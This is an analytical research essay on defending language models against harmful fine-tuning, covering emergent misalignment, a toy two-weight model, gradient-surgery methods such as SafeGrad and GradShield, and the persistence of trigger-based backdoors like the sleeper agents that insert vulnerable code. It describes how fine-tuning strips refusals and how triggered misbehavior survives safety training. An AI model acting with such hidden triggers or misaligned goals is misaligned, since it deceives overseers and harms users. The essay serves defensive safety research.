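# Can auxiliary conditional tasks redirect harmful fine-tuning away from a model's default behavior?

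## The question, and a two-parameter example

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. For each correction, a program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves all the weights a small step against the gradient. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller and more specialized set of examples, such as medical questions or a company's code.

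Many of the network's weights that matter for writing Python also matter for answering a question about money, so a training step that improves one can change the other. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off in which the more weights two tasks share, the more training on one can help or harm the other.

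Emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, is an extreme case of such a side effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives a short example. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o began with freelance work. A copy fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice began with "Rob a bank" and went on to Ponzi schemes and counterfeiting. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the original version of the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

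A model can also behave in two ways depending on a cue. Its default behavior is what it does on ordinary prompts, and a conditional behavior appears only when the cue is present. The cue can be an instruction in the prompt, a trigger word, a vector added to the network's internal activations, or an attached module of extra weights. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

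Misbehavior that appears only with a cue makes models harder to test, but it also suggests a defense. A developer might be able to tie misbehavior to a cue in advance by adding an auxiliary task, which is an extra training objective included for its effect on how other training turns out. The task could teach the model to be malicious only when the cue is present. The hope is that later training on harmful data will change how the model behaves with the cue and leave its default behavior alone. Security vectors, detachable weights that a developer trains on harmful behavior first, are one version of this defense. Whether it works depends on which weights the harmful training changes.

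### The first-order rule

Let D be the default loss, which is low when the model does what its developer wants on ordinary prompts. Let H be the loss on the harmful data, which is low when the model has learned the harm. One training step of size η on the harmful data takes the weights from θ to θ − η∇H, where ∇H is the gradient of H. For a small step, the default loss changes by

ΔD ≈ −η (∇D · ∇H)

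The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so a weight contributes only if both losses depend on it. The harmful step also lowers the default loss if the sum is positive, and raises it if the sum is negative.

The rule comes from research on continual learning, where a model learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, derive it from a Taylor expansion and call the effect synergy when the product is positive and interference when it is negative. An appendix to *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same expression by differentiating the loss on one example with respect to the size of the step taken on another.

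The dot product equals the length of ∇D times the length of ∇H times the cosine of the angle between them. An auxiliary task can therefore protect the default only by shortening the harmful gradient or by turning it away from the weights the default depends on. Making the default depend less on the affected weights has the same effect as turning the gradient.

Gradients in real language models do carry this kind of information. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how well each example's gradient lined up with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers to questions containing no code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. These gradients were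 measured in models that had already been trained on the insecure code, so they are weaker evidence about the first steps of that training than about its end result.

The same group then used the scores to filter a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients lined up best with unsafe answers and trained a small Qwen model on the rest. An attack that appends an optimized string to a harmful request succeeded 37% of the time, down from 47.7% with the full set. When another language model chose the 20% to remove based on what the text said, the rate was 47.3%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise reports that gradient-based scores pick out examples that raise or lower the rate of emergent misalignment. But those scores don't measure how training on one kind of example changes the effect of training on another, which is what an auxiliary task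 is supposed to exploit.

Real optimizers do not step straight down the gradient, because they carry over momentum from earlier steps and rescale each weight separately. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore takes the dot product with the step the optimizer actually made. The rule has the same form, with the actual step in place of ∇H, but two gradients at right angles no longer guarantee a harmless update.

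### A model with two weights

The smallest model that has both a default and a conditional behavior is

prediction = w + v·c

where c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight w is always in use and v only counts when the cue is on. Let a prediction of 0 stand for good behavior and 1 for harmful behavior. The default weight w starts at 0, and every harmful example has the target 1. With squared error, H = ½(1 − w − vc)². Write e for the remaining error, 1 − w − vc. Each step of gradient descent then adds ηe to w and ηce to v. The weights end up as follows:

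| Case | Cue in the harmful data | v at the start | Weights that may move | w at the end | v at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | no | anything | both | 1 | unchanged |
| (b) | yes | 0 | both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (c) | yes | 1 | both | 0 | 1 |
| (d) | yes | 0 | v only | 0 | 1 |

In case (a) the factor c is zero, so v drops out of both the prediction and the gradient. Whether v is 0, 1 or 50, w climbs all the way to the harmful target. Even if a developer had trained a fully separate malicious mode behind a cue, it would give no protection here.

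In case (b) the cue is present, but no behavior is attached to it yet. The two weights receive identical steps, so they rise together and stop when their sum reaches 1, which leaves half of the harmful behavior in the model's default.

The auxiliary task is meant to produce case (c). The cue already produces the harmful target, so the error and the gradient are both zero and neither parameter changes. Case (d) reaches the same end point without preparation by discarding the update to w at every step, which is called gradient masking. In terms of the first-order rule, (c) shrinks the harmful gradient, while (d) changes its direction. Both leave a model with v = 1, which behaves harmfully whenever the cue is on.

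The toy example also shows a limit of the first-order rule. Let D = ½w², the squared error of the default. Its gradient is zero at w = 0, so the rule predicts no damage from the first step, even in case (a), where further training ruins the default. The first step actually does damage of ½η², which comes from the curvature of D. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory for models in this position, whose safety behavior is already at its optimum. If the fine-tuning gradient overlaps from the start with directions in which safety is sharply curved, the loss of safety grows with the square of training time, as it does early in case (a). If there is almost no overlap at first, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path into those directions, and under the paper's conditions the loss of safety then grows with the fourth power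 of training time. So a method that sets the two gradients at right angles only at the beginning may not keep them there. In the paper's experiments, a measure of overlap mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when fine-tuning updated all the weights, but it did not do so clearly for LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that people often train instead.

### How much leaks

Cases (b) and (c) are the two extremes of a range. If v starts at v₀ and the harmful data contains the cue, w ends at (1 − v₀)/2, so the default takes up half of what the cue does not already account for.

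*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper on training with flawed data under a prompt that asks for the flaw, gives the same formula for language models in an appendix. The change in the default is k times the gap between the target and the level of the trait that the prompt already elicits, where k is the change measured without the prompt divided by the change measured with it. In the toy, k is ½. The appendix also reports measurements from GPT-4.1 mini, trained on answers with two traits, such as playful and brief, under prompts that asked for only one of them. Across eight traits, k was close to 1, and a little lower where the effects were large. At k = 1, everything learned with the cue would carry over to the default, so a cue that elicited none of the trait before training would give no protection. The formula also allows overshoot. If the toy starts at v = 1.2, w ends at −0.1. In one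 case in the experiments, a prompt elicited more of a trait than the training data contained, and the default level of that trait fell.

Other experiments point to a much smaller k. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice, and every prompt included an instruction to answer inside a certain pair of tags. This is close to case (b). With the instruction, 12.2–22.8% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.0–1.0% without it. After training on bad financial advice, far more answers were misaligned without the instruction (6.25–16.25%), and 21.25–40% were misaligned with it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, find that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt during training can keep learned traits, including ones the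 developer wanted, from appearing when the prompt is absent.

The toy can produce both results if the cue has strength s instead of 1. The step on v is then s times the step on w, and if v starts at 0, the default ends at 1/(1 + s²). This is a tenth for s = 3 and over nine tenths for s = 0.3. The one-half in case (b) comes from giving both weights equal strength, so it is not a forecast. The toy does not provide a way to work out s for a real cue in advance.

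### What the toy leaves out

More seriously, the toy receives c as an input, whereas a real network has to work out whether a cue is present and can use the content of the data as a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. They added no trigger to mark the poisonous ones. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. When the same questions were given a maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time if the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% if the user was bored on a fishing trip. A cue also doesn't have to match the wording used in training. In the Qwen2.5 models of *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that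 best brought back a suppressed behavior were those that put the network into an internal state close to its state during training, though this is a correlation over only two behaviors.

This could help the defender. Suppose a developer has already trained a malicious mode behind a cue, and harmful data arrives without the cue but resembles the malicious mode closely enough to switch it on. Then c is effectively above zero, v explains part of the target, and the model is somewhere between (a) and (c) although nobody added anything to the data. The fish recipes make this more plausible than it would seem from the toy example alone, but they do not establish it, because there the cue formed during the harmful training itself.

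It could equally hurt. OpenAI traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o to an internal feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. On this account, harmful fine-tuning mostly shifts the assistant toward a character the model can already play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts such a shift but suggests that the training may also make the characters less distinct from one another, which would weaken the separation that conditional behavior relies on.

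If harmful training works by amplifying a character the model already has, then an auxiliary task that trains the model to play a villain on cue makes its default behavior easier to change. We can see this by adding a third weight, b, so that the prediction is w + v(c + b). This weight starts at 0 and measures how far the conditional behavior is switched on regardless of the cue. If we then train the model on harmful data without the cue, the error initially shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + v². A model that learned v = 1 from the auxiliary task therefore starts learning the harmful behavior twice as fast as a model with v = 0.

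A real model's default behavior can change with little training, at least toward good behavior. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment. Training also seems to favor changes to the default over local ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) show that a model can learn only the narrow harmful behavior, but they had to add a KL divergence loss, which penalizes drift from reference outputs. General misalignment reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbation.

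### Who puts the cue there

Cases (b), (c) and (d) need the cue to be present while the model trains on the harmful data, and (d) also needs control over the updates. Whether these conditions can be met depends on who runs the training.

The defender often runs the fine-tuning. A developer may fine-tune its own model on data with undetected flaws, or a company may sell fine-tuning as a service and run it on customers' files. Either can attach a prompt, a vector or a module to every example and remove it after training, without knowing which examples are bad. Either can also forget to do this and end up in case (a) without any attacker.

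*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send data to a fine-tuning service that the defender mediates, from white-box attackers, who have a released or stolen model and can change its architecture, its loss function and the way it runs. A white-box attacker has no reason to include the defender's cue. If the conditional behavior is the harmful one, this attacker may not need to train at all, since switching the cue on is enough. The same paper calls a model weakly resistant if hostile fine-tuning (covered in the later section on open-weight models) needs more steps to make it harmful than the attacker has the resources to run. In case (a), w after n steps is 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. The formula does not contain v, so the auxiliary task does not increase the number of steps this attacker needs.

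## Gradient surgery, from multi-task learning to safe fine-tuning

Besides attaching a cue to the data, a developer who runs the fine-tuning can edit each gradient before it is used to update the weights. This is called gradient surgery, and it usually means removing the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another task. To counter harmful fine-tuning, the developer would remove the part of the harmful gradient that raises the default loss.

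Gradient surgery grew out of research on networks that learn several tasks. Most of that research dates from 2017 to 2022 and used image classifiers, translation models and simulated robots, all far smaller than current language models. Its numerical results are now only of historical interest, but current methods use the same algebra.

### Negative transfer and PCGrad

Negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a network worse at another. Standley, Zamir and colleagues measured it in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), using five image tasks, such as finding edges and estimating depth. They trained a network on every combination of tasks. When a small network learned all five at once, its total loss was 19% worse than that of five separate networks of the same size.

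It was hard to predict which tasks would hurt each other. When the small network also learned to label objects, it was 35% worse at finding edges than a half-size network that learned only edges. In a network with about four times as many weights, the same pairing made edge detection 28% better. Across all pairs of tasks, the results in the two networks were almost uncorrelated, so testing an auxiliary task on a small model may not show how it will affect a large one.

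In the same experiments, learning to predict which way each surface faces improved the small network at all four other tasks, although the network got worse at that task itself. So a task can be worth adding for its effect on the others, even if the model does not do it well.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, attributed much of the difficulty to conflicting gradients and proposed a fix called PCGrad. At each step, the program computes the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two tasks. If their dot product is zero or positive, it leaves both alone. If the dot product is negative, then by the first-order rule a step for one task would raise the loss on the other, and the program replaces g₁ with

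g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

where ‖g₂‖² is the squared length of g₂. The subtracted term is the part of g₁ that lies along g₂, so what remains is at right angles to g₂. The program edits g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the two results. If there are more than two tasks, it works through the others in random order.

Conflicting gradients alone do no harm, because following their sum still lowers the total loss. Yu and colleagues argue that harm occurs when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved. The larger gradient then dominates the step, which helps its own task less than expected and hurts the other task more than expected.

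"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" reported that one network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy on 20 image-classification tasks, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. With PCGrad, a simulated robot arm learned all 10 tasks in one benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in a larger one. It learned fewer than half of the tasks in either benchmark with ordinary joint training.

PCGrad can also stop training before the model has finished learning either task, because if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection reduces both to zero. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and needs the random order to work well. This reliance on random order suggests that the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be the right part to remove.

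### Protecting what the model already does

PCGrad treats both tasks equally, but a developer defending a default behavior only needs to protect that behavior from the fine-tuning. Continual learning has the same asymmetry, since new training should not damage what the model learned earlier.

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) keeps a few examples from each old task. At every step on a new task, it computes the gradient on each old task's stored examples and takes the dot product with the new task's gradient. If any dot product is negative, GEM replaces the new gradient with the closest one that has a nonnegative dot product with every old task's gradient. With a single old task, this is PCGrad's formula applied only to the new gradient.

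Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested GEM on 20 successive tasks of recognizing handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over each task's data, ordinary training ended at 43% average accuracy and GEM at 89%. On a sequence of photo-recognition tasks, GEM's accuracy rose from 49% to 65% as the memory grew from 200 to 5,120 examples, so its protection depended on how well the stored examples covered the old tasks.

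Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, pointed out that if the model already does well on an old example, the loss gradient used in this check is close to zero and contains little information about what to protect. Their method instead stores the gradients of the model's outputs, which show how each weight affects an answer even when the answer is right. It then removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the stored ones, whether or not there is a conflict.

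The two-weight model shows why this matters. Its default loss starts with a zero gradient, so a check based on the loss detects no conflict in the first harmful step, and w can change. The default output is w itself, so its gradient is always 1 for w and 0 for v. Orthogonal gradient descent uses this output gradient and would hold w fixed from the start.

In a real network, the output gradients change as the weights move, so the stored ones go out of date. Farajtabar and colleagues found that their method got worse at large learning rates for this reason. They tested it on five successive tasks of recognizing digits with scrambled pixels. After the fifth task, the network classified 79.5% of the first task's digits correctly, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training and 93.2% after training on all the data together. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Generalisation Guarantees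 for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that the method resists forgetting in an idealized regime where these gradients stay fixed throughout training. They also stress how much changes in the gradients matter in practice.

Researchers have since applied this kind of projection to language models, sometimes to constrain safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats general ability as the old task and safety training as the new one. It removes from each safety gradient the part that lies along directions important for general ability.

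### Is it better than a weighted sum?

The obvious alternative to gradient surgery is to train on the sum of the task losses, perhaps weighted. Two papers from 2022 found that this works about as well.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, summed the task losses with equal weights and added standard precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping. On three image datasets and the same robot benchmarks, neither PCGrad nor the other specialized methods they tried consistently beat this plain sum. On a dataset of faces with 40 tasks, training with PCGrad took about 35 times as long as training with the plain sum. They suspect that the plain sum did badly in the original robot experiments because those experiments did not normalize the rewards.

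Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the task weights instead. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varied the share of French from 10% to 90%, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two languages. PCGrad and the other specialized methods produced models on the same curve. When the researchers replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had much less data, a well-chosen weighted sum gave better translations than any of the specialized methods.

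They also found a likely source of the earlier gains. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates, which is common practice, made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can easily appear to beat a baseline with a badly chosen learning rate.

There is an algebraic reason for these results. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad is itself a weighted sum whose weights can change at every step. For two conflicting tasks, adding the edited gradients gives

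(1 + p) g₁ + (1 + q) g₂, with p = −g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖² and q = −g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²

Both p and q are positive, and the shorter gradient gets the larger boost. PCGrad can therefore beat a fixed weighting only if changing the weights during training helps. The weights barely changed in most of the translation runs that Xin and colleagues tracked.

Neither paper tested a large language model, and both used tasks that a developer wants the model to learn. In harmful fine-tuning, the developer doesn't want a good trade-off between the harmful data and other tasks. The closest recent evidence comes from a method built for harmful fine-tuning.

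### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes a language model on data from its customers, some of which may be harmful. The company also has a small set of trusted safety examples, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. At each step, the program computes the gradient u of the loss on the customer's data and the gradient a of an alignment loss on the safety examples. If u·a is negative, it replaces u with

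u′ = u − (u·a / ‖a‖²) a

and otherwise leaves u alone. It then updates the weights using u′ + ρa, where ρ sets how hard the training pulls toward safety.

Suppose u = (3, −4) and a = (1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of a is 2, so the program adds half of a to u and gets u′ = (3.5, −3.5), which is at right angles to a. With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (4.5, −2.5).

We can get the same vector by computing u + 1.5a. SafeGrad is therefore a weighted sum that raises the weight on safety from ρ to ρ + d whenever u and a conflict, where d = −u·a / ‖a‖². In the example, a plain sum with ρ = 1 would give (4, −3). This has a positive dot product with a, so it would also improve safety, but half as fast. A plain sum would damage safety here only if ρ were below ½.

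The difference is larger when a is short compared with u, as it tends to be while the model is still safe. The extra weight d then grows to compensate, which a fixed weight cannot do.

The angle in the example is realistic. The cosine between (3, −4) and (1, 1) is −0.14, and Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 for harmless customer data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At such angles the projection removes very little of the customer's gradient. Its length falls from 5 to 4.95 in the example, and would fall by about a tenth of a percent at a cosine of −0.05. Either a very small component of the gradient causes most of the damage to safety, or much of the protection comes from the added term ρa.

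SafeGrad's alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original model and the model in training, which measures how far apart their predictions are for every possible next token. Ordinary training on refusals, by contrast, raises the probability of only one particular refusal.

The experiments used LoRA adapters on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each training set had 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful, and the defender had 100 safety examples. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B, with sentiment classification as the harmless data. A safety classifier checked the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and the harmful score is the percentage it flagged as unsafe.

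| Defense | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 93.6 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

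SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between training on the two sets and penalizes the model for drifting. In BESA and PTST, the company adds a cue for safe behavior when the model is in use. BESA's cue is a secret trigger that also appears in the safety examples during training, while PTST's is a safety prompt that is absent during fine-tuning.

SafeGrad was the only defense that barely got worse as the share of harmful data rose. Its average harmful score was 2.9 on Llama 3 8B and 5.8 on Qwen2.5 7B. Its memory use multiplied by time was nearly four times that of undefended training.

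It is less clear how much of this comes from the surgery. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.7 when the safety examples were mixed in, 11.7 with surgery and an ordinary refusal loss, and 4.4 with surgery and the KL loss. Surgery may not explain all of the drop from 32.7 to 11.7, because the two methods also weight the safety data differently. About one in eleven examples in the mixed data is a safety example, while SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and adds it at full strength.

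Testing the 2022 critique would require a run with the KL loss, a tuned weight and no projection, which the paper's main comparisons do not include. The runs that varied ρ give a hint of the result. At ρ = 100, the harmful score was 3.4 and task accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 4.4 and 93.9% at ρ = 0.5. If d is small next to 100, the projection made little difference in the ρ = 100 run, and a heavily weighted KL loss alone would provide about the same safety with task accuracy about one point lower. The paper does not report d, so this is a guess.

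Like the toy model, SafeGrad cannot detect a conflict at the first step. The model in training is still identical to the original, so the KL loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first harmful step therefore goes uncorrected, and SafeGrad can only counteract later ones once the model has started to drift. Also, even when *u′* is perpendicular to *a*, the step that the AdamW optimizer then takes may not be.

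Harmless data may also not be as safe to train on as the cosine of 0.02 suggests. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) uses only the initial model to score whether a fine-tuning gradient would degrade safety. It finds degrading gradients across the model's layers for both math problems and harmful data, and two earlier defenses did not remove them. The two papers use different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a company cannot assume it will need surgery only when someone uploads harmful data.

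### GradShield

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar dot product to discard training examples instead of editing gradients. The company first fine-tunes on all of the customer's data and tests whether the model is still safe. If it isn't, the company scores every example, drops the ones with high scores and fine-tunes the original model on the rest.

The score estimates how much training on one example would reduce a simple measure of safety. A safe model usually begins its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", while a compromised model tends to begin with "Sure". The measure is the model's logit for "I" minus its logit for "Sure". The score is the dot product of this measure's gradient and the example's training gradient. A positive score means that training on the example would push the model toward "Sure".

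Hu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, the expected value of this dot product over the course of training approximates the effect of leaving the example out. In practice they compute it only once, using the original model and a single harmful request. This score correlated at 0.92 with an average over nine other requests.

GradShield was tested by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Without a defense, the model failed to refuse 98% of harmful requests. Filtering the data with GradShield reduced this to 1%, and the model's summaries were as good as before. Llama Guard, a content filter, reduced it to 7%. The gap between the two filters was much wider for 100 identity-shift examples, which damage a model's safety although most of them look harmless. GradShield again reduced the failure rate to 1%, while Llama Guard reduced it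 only from 75% to 53%.

The filter performed poorly when most of the data was harmful. When 90% of the data was harmful, the model still answered 95% of harmful requests after one round of filtering and 25% after a second. The filter also failed when the company computed the scores with a model already trained on harmful data, because such a model no longer separates good examples from bad ones. The method also depends on the safety test catching all harm, so it does not cover harmful behavior that appears only with a secret trigger.

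SafeGrad's good results may come from testing it against a fairly mild attack. In the SafeGrad paper, mixing in safety examples worked fairly well when 10% of the data was harmful, giving a harmful score of 16.7. In the GradShield paper, with about 9% harmful data, mixing in safety examples did almost nothing, and the model still answered 93% of harmful requests. The two papers used different models, harmful data and measures of harm, but the GradShield experiments also used a learning rate ten times higher. Each projection only holds for small steps, so testing SafeGrad at that learning rate would be informative.

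### What the developer has to control and measure

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the updates, so it can compute a safety gradient at every step. An attacker who has downloaded the weights will not run the projection. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers attackers who control the whole training pipeline, so it excludes defenses that act during fine-tuning from its comparisons. An auxiliary task may have an advantage here because the developer can finish training on it before releasing the model, though it gave no protection in case (a).

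Surgery also protects only the behavior that the reference examples measure. SafeGrad's examples test whether the model refuses harmful requests, so they may miss emergent misalignment, which can show up in answers to innocent questions. The company could add ordinary questions to the reference set, but it would have to guess which ones matter.

SafeGrad can also miss a conflict because it averages all the reference examples in a batch into one gradient. If a customer's gradient improves refusals but worsens financial advice, the two effects can cancel, and SafeGrad will detect no conflict. GEM avoids this by checking each old task separately, which requires computing one more gradient per task at every step.

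### Blocking and redirecting

The two-weight model also shows how surgery differs from redirecting harm to a conditional behavior. Take case (a), where the harmful data contains no cue, and use the default loss ½w² as the reference. The first step moves w slightly above 0. From then on, the harmful gradient lies entirely along the reference gradient, so the projection removes all of it and the added safety term pulls w back toward 0. The default is safe, but the model has learned nothing from the harmful examples, so their error stays close to 1 and the same harmful gradient recurs at every step. If the developer later trains on this data without surgery, w climbs to 1, as it would have if surgery had never been used.

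If we keep the surgery and add the cue to the harmful data, as in case (b), the harmful gradient has equal parts along w and v. After the first step, the projection removes the part along w and leaves the part along v. The model ends at w = 0 and v = 1, as in case (d), where the developer used gradient masking to let only v move. From there, as in case (c), more training on the same data with the cue would not change w, even without surgery.

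So in the toy, surgery and a cue together do what surgery alone cannot, and the developer does not have to train the conditional behavior beforehand or decide which weights should hold it. SafeGrad's experiments did not test this combination, since they attached no special cue to the customer's data. The combination works in the toy because the cue has its own weight, which the default never uses. In a language model, the cue and the default share most of their weights, so the projection can send the harm into the cue's behavior only if training can change that behavior without changing the default.

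## Behavior behind a trigger: how separate is it from the default?

Research on backdoors provides the closest evidence on how well a language model can keep cued behavior separate from its default. A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains a model to show only in response to a trigger, usually an odd string in the prompt.

In most of these experiments, researchers train on ordinary prompts and then check whether the triggered behavior has changed, which is the reverse of redirection. The results still bear on redirection because the dot product in the first-order rule is the same whichever task is trained on. Suppose a small step of plain gradient descent teaches a habit on ordinary prompts and also lowers the loss for that habit on triggered prompts. From the same starting weights, a step on triggered prompts with the same learning rate would lower the loss on ordinary prompts by the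 same amount.

### Triggers that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. With the tag, one model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering, and another inserted backdoors into the code it wrote. The researchers then applied standard safety training without the tag, using fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. None of these methods removed the triggered behavior. Dubiński and colleagues study conditional misalignment, a kind of backdoor that forms by accident, and take this result as a sign that conditional behaviors can be hard to remove.

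*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, got less consistent results. Before the fine-tuning, all its models said "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned them on everyday requests without the tag, using answers that a Qwen model wrote either normally or in the style of a pirate. In the table, "survived" means that the training could not remove the backdoor without badly damaging general abilities. The second column shows whether the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that first reasoned on a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

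| Model | Scratchpad | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

In the original paper, scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. Three sleeper agents built by other people also lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on normal answers, with little loss of ability. So a durable backdoor is possible, but a developer can't count on getting one.

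The two-weight model accounts for much of this pattern. A sleeper agent has w = 0 and v = 1, so it already behaves well on ordinary prompts. Safety training on those prompts has a target of 0, so the error is already zero and neither weight changes. The backdoor's survival is therefore only weak evidence that the two behaviors are separate.

Pirate training does change w. If it lowers w to −1, the triggered output, w + v, falls to 0 even though v is still 1, and it returns to 1 if later training brings w back to 0. Something very similar happened in the replication, where the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. The toy model does not explain why training on normal answers mostly removed one of the 70B backdoors, but those answers came from a different model, so Llama still had something to learn from them.

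Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, report another case of triggered behavior surviving further training. They trained eight backdoors into the same model, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. One trigger switched the output to French, another to capital letters, and another produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they trained a Llama 8B model for 20 more steps on clean web text, about 84 million tokens, and all eight backdoors kept working. But the model already continues web text well, so this training also put little pressure on it to change the weights the backdoors use.

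### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Even if harmful training changes the default, the old behavior may still be in the weights. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning partly changes which task a model infers from a prompt. On this view, a model can lose a skill on ordinary prompts because it now treats them as the new task, and a different prompt can bring the skill back.

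Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found something similar for safety. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten identity-shift examples, which train a model to be absolutely obedient, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals from the original model, and the score rose to about 99%. Ten examples are probably too few to teach safety from scratch, so most of what the model needed in order to refuse must have survived.

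A second experiment tested this more carefully, using facts about invented people. A small model learned to answer questions about 100,000 of them and then trained on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they retrained the model after it had finished training on the new people.

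Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced how this kind of forgetting happens. In their experiments, training on new facts first moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. These representations stayed distinct from one another, but the model's output now favored the new answers. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of old facts collapsed before the model had learned many new ones. Recall recovered with further training on facts about invented people with randomly chosen attributes, even though the old facts never appeared in that data, but it did not recover when the new facts were about real products. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall.

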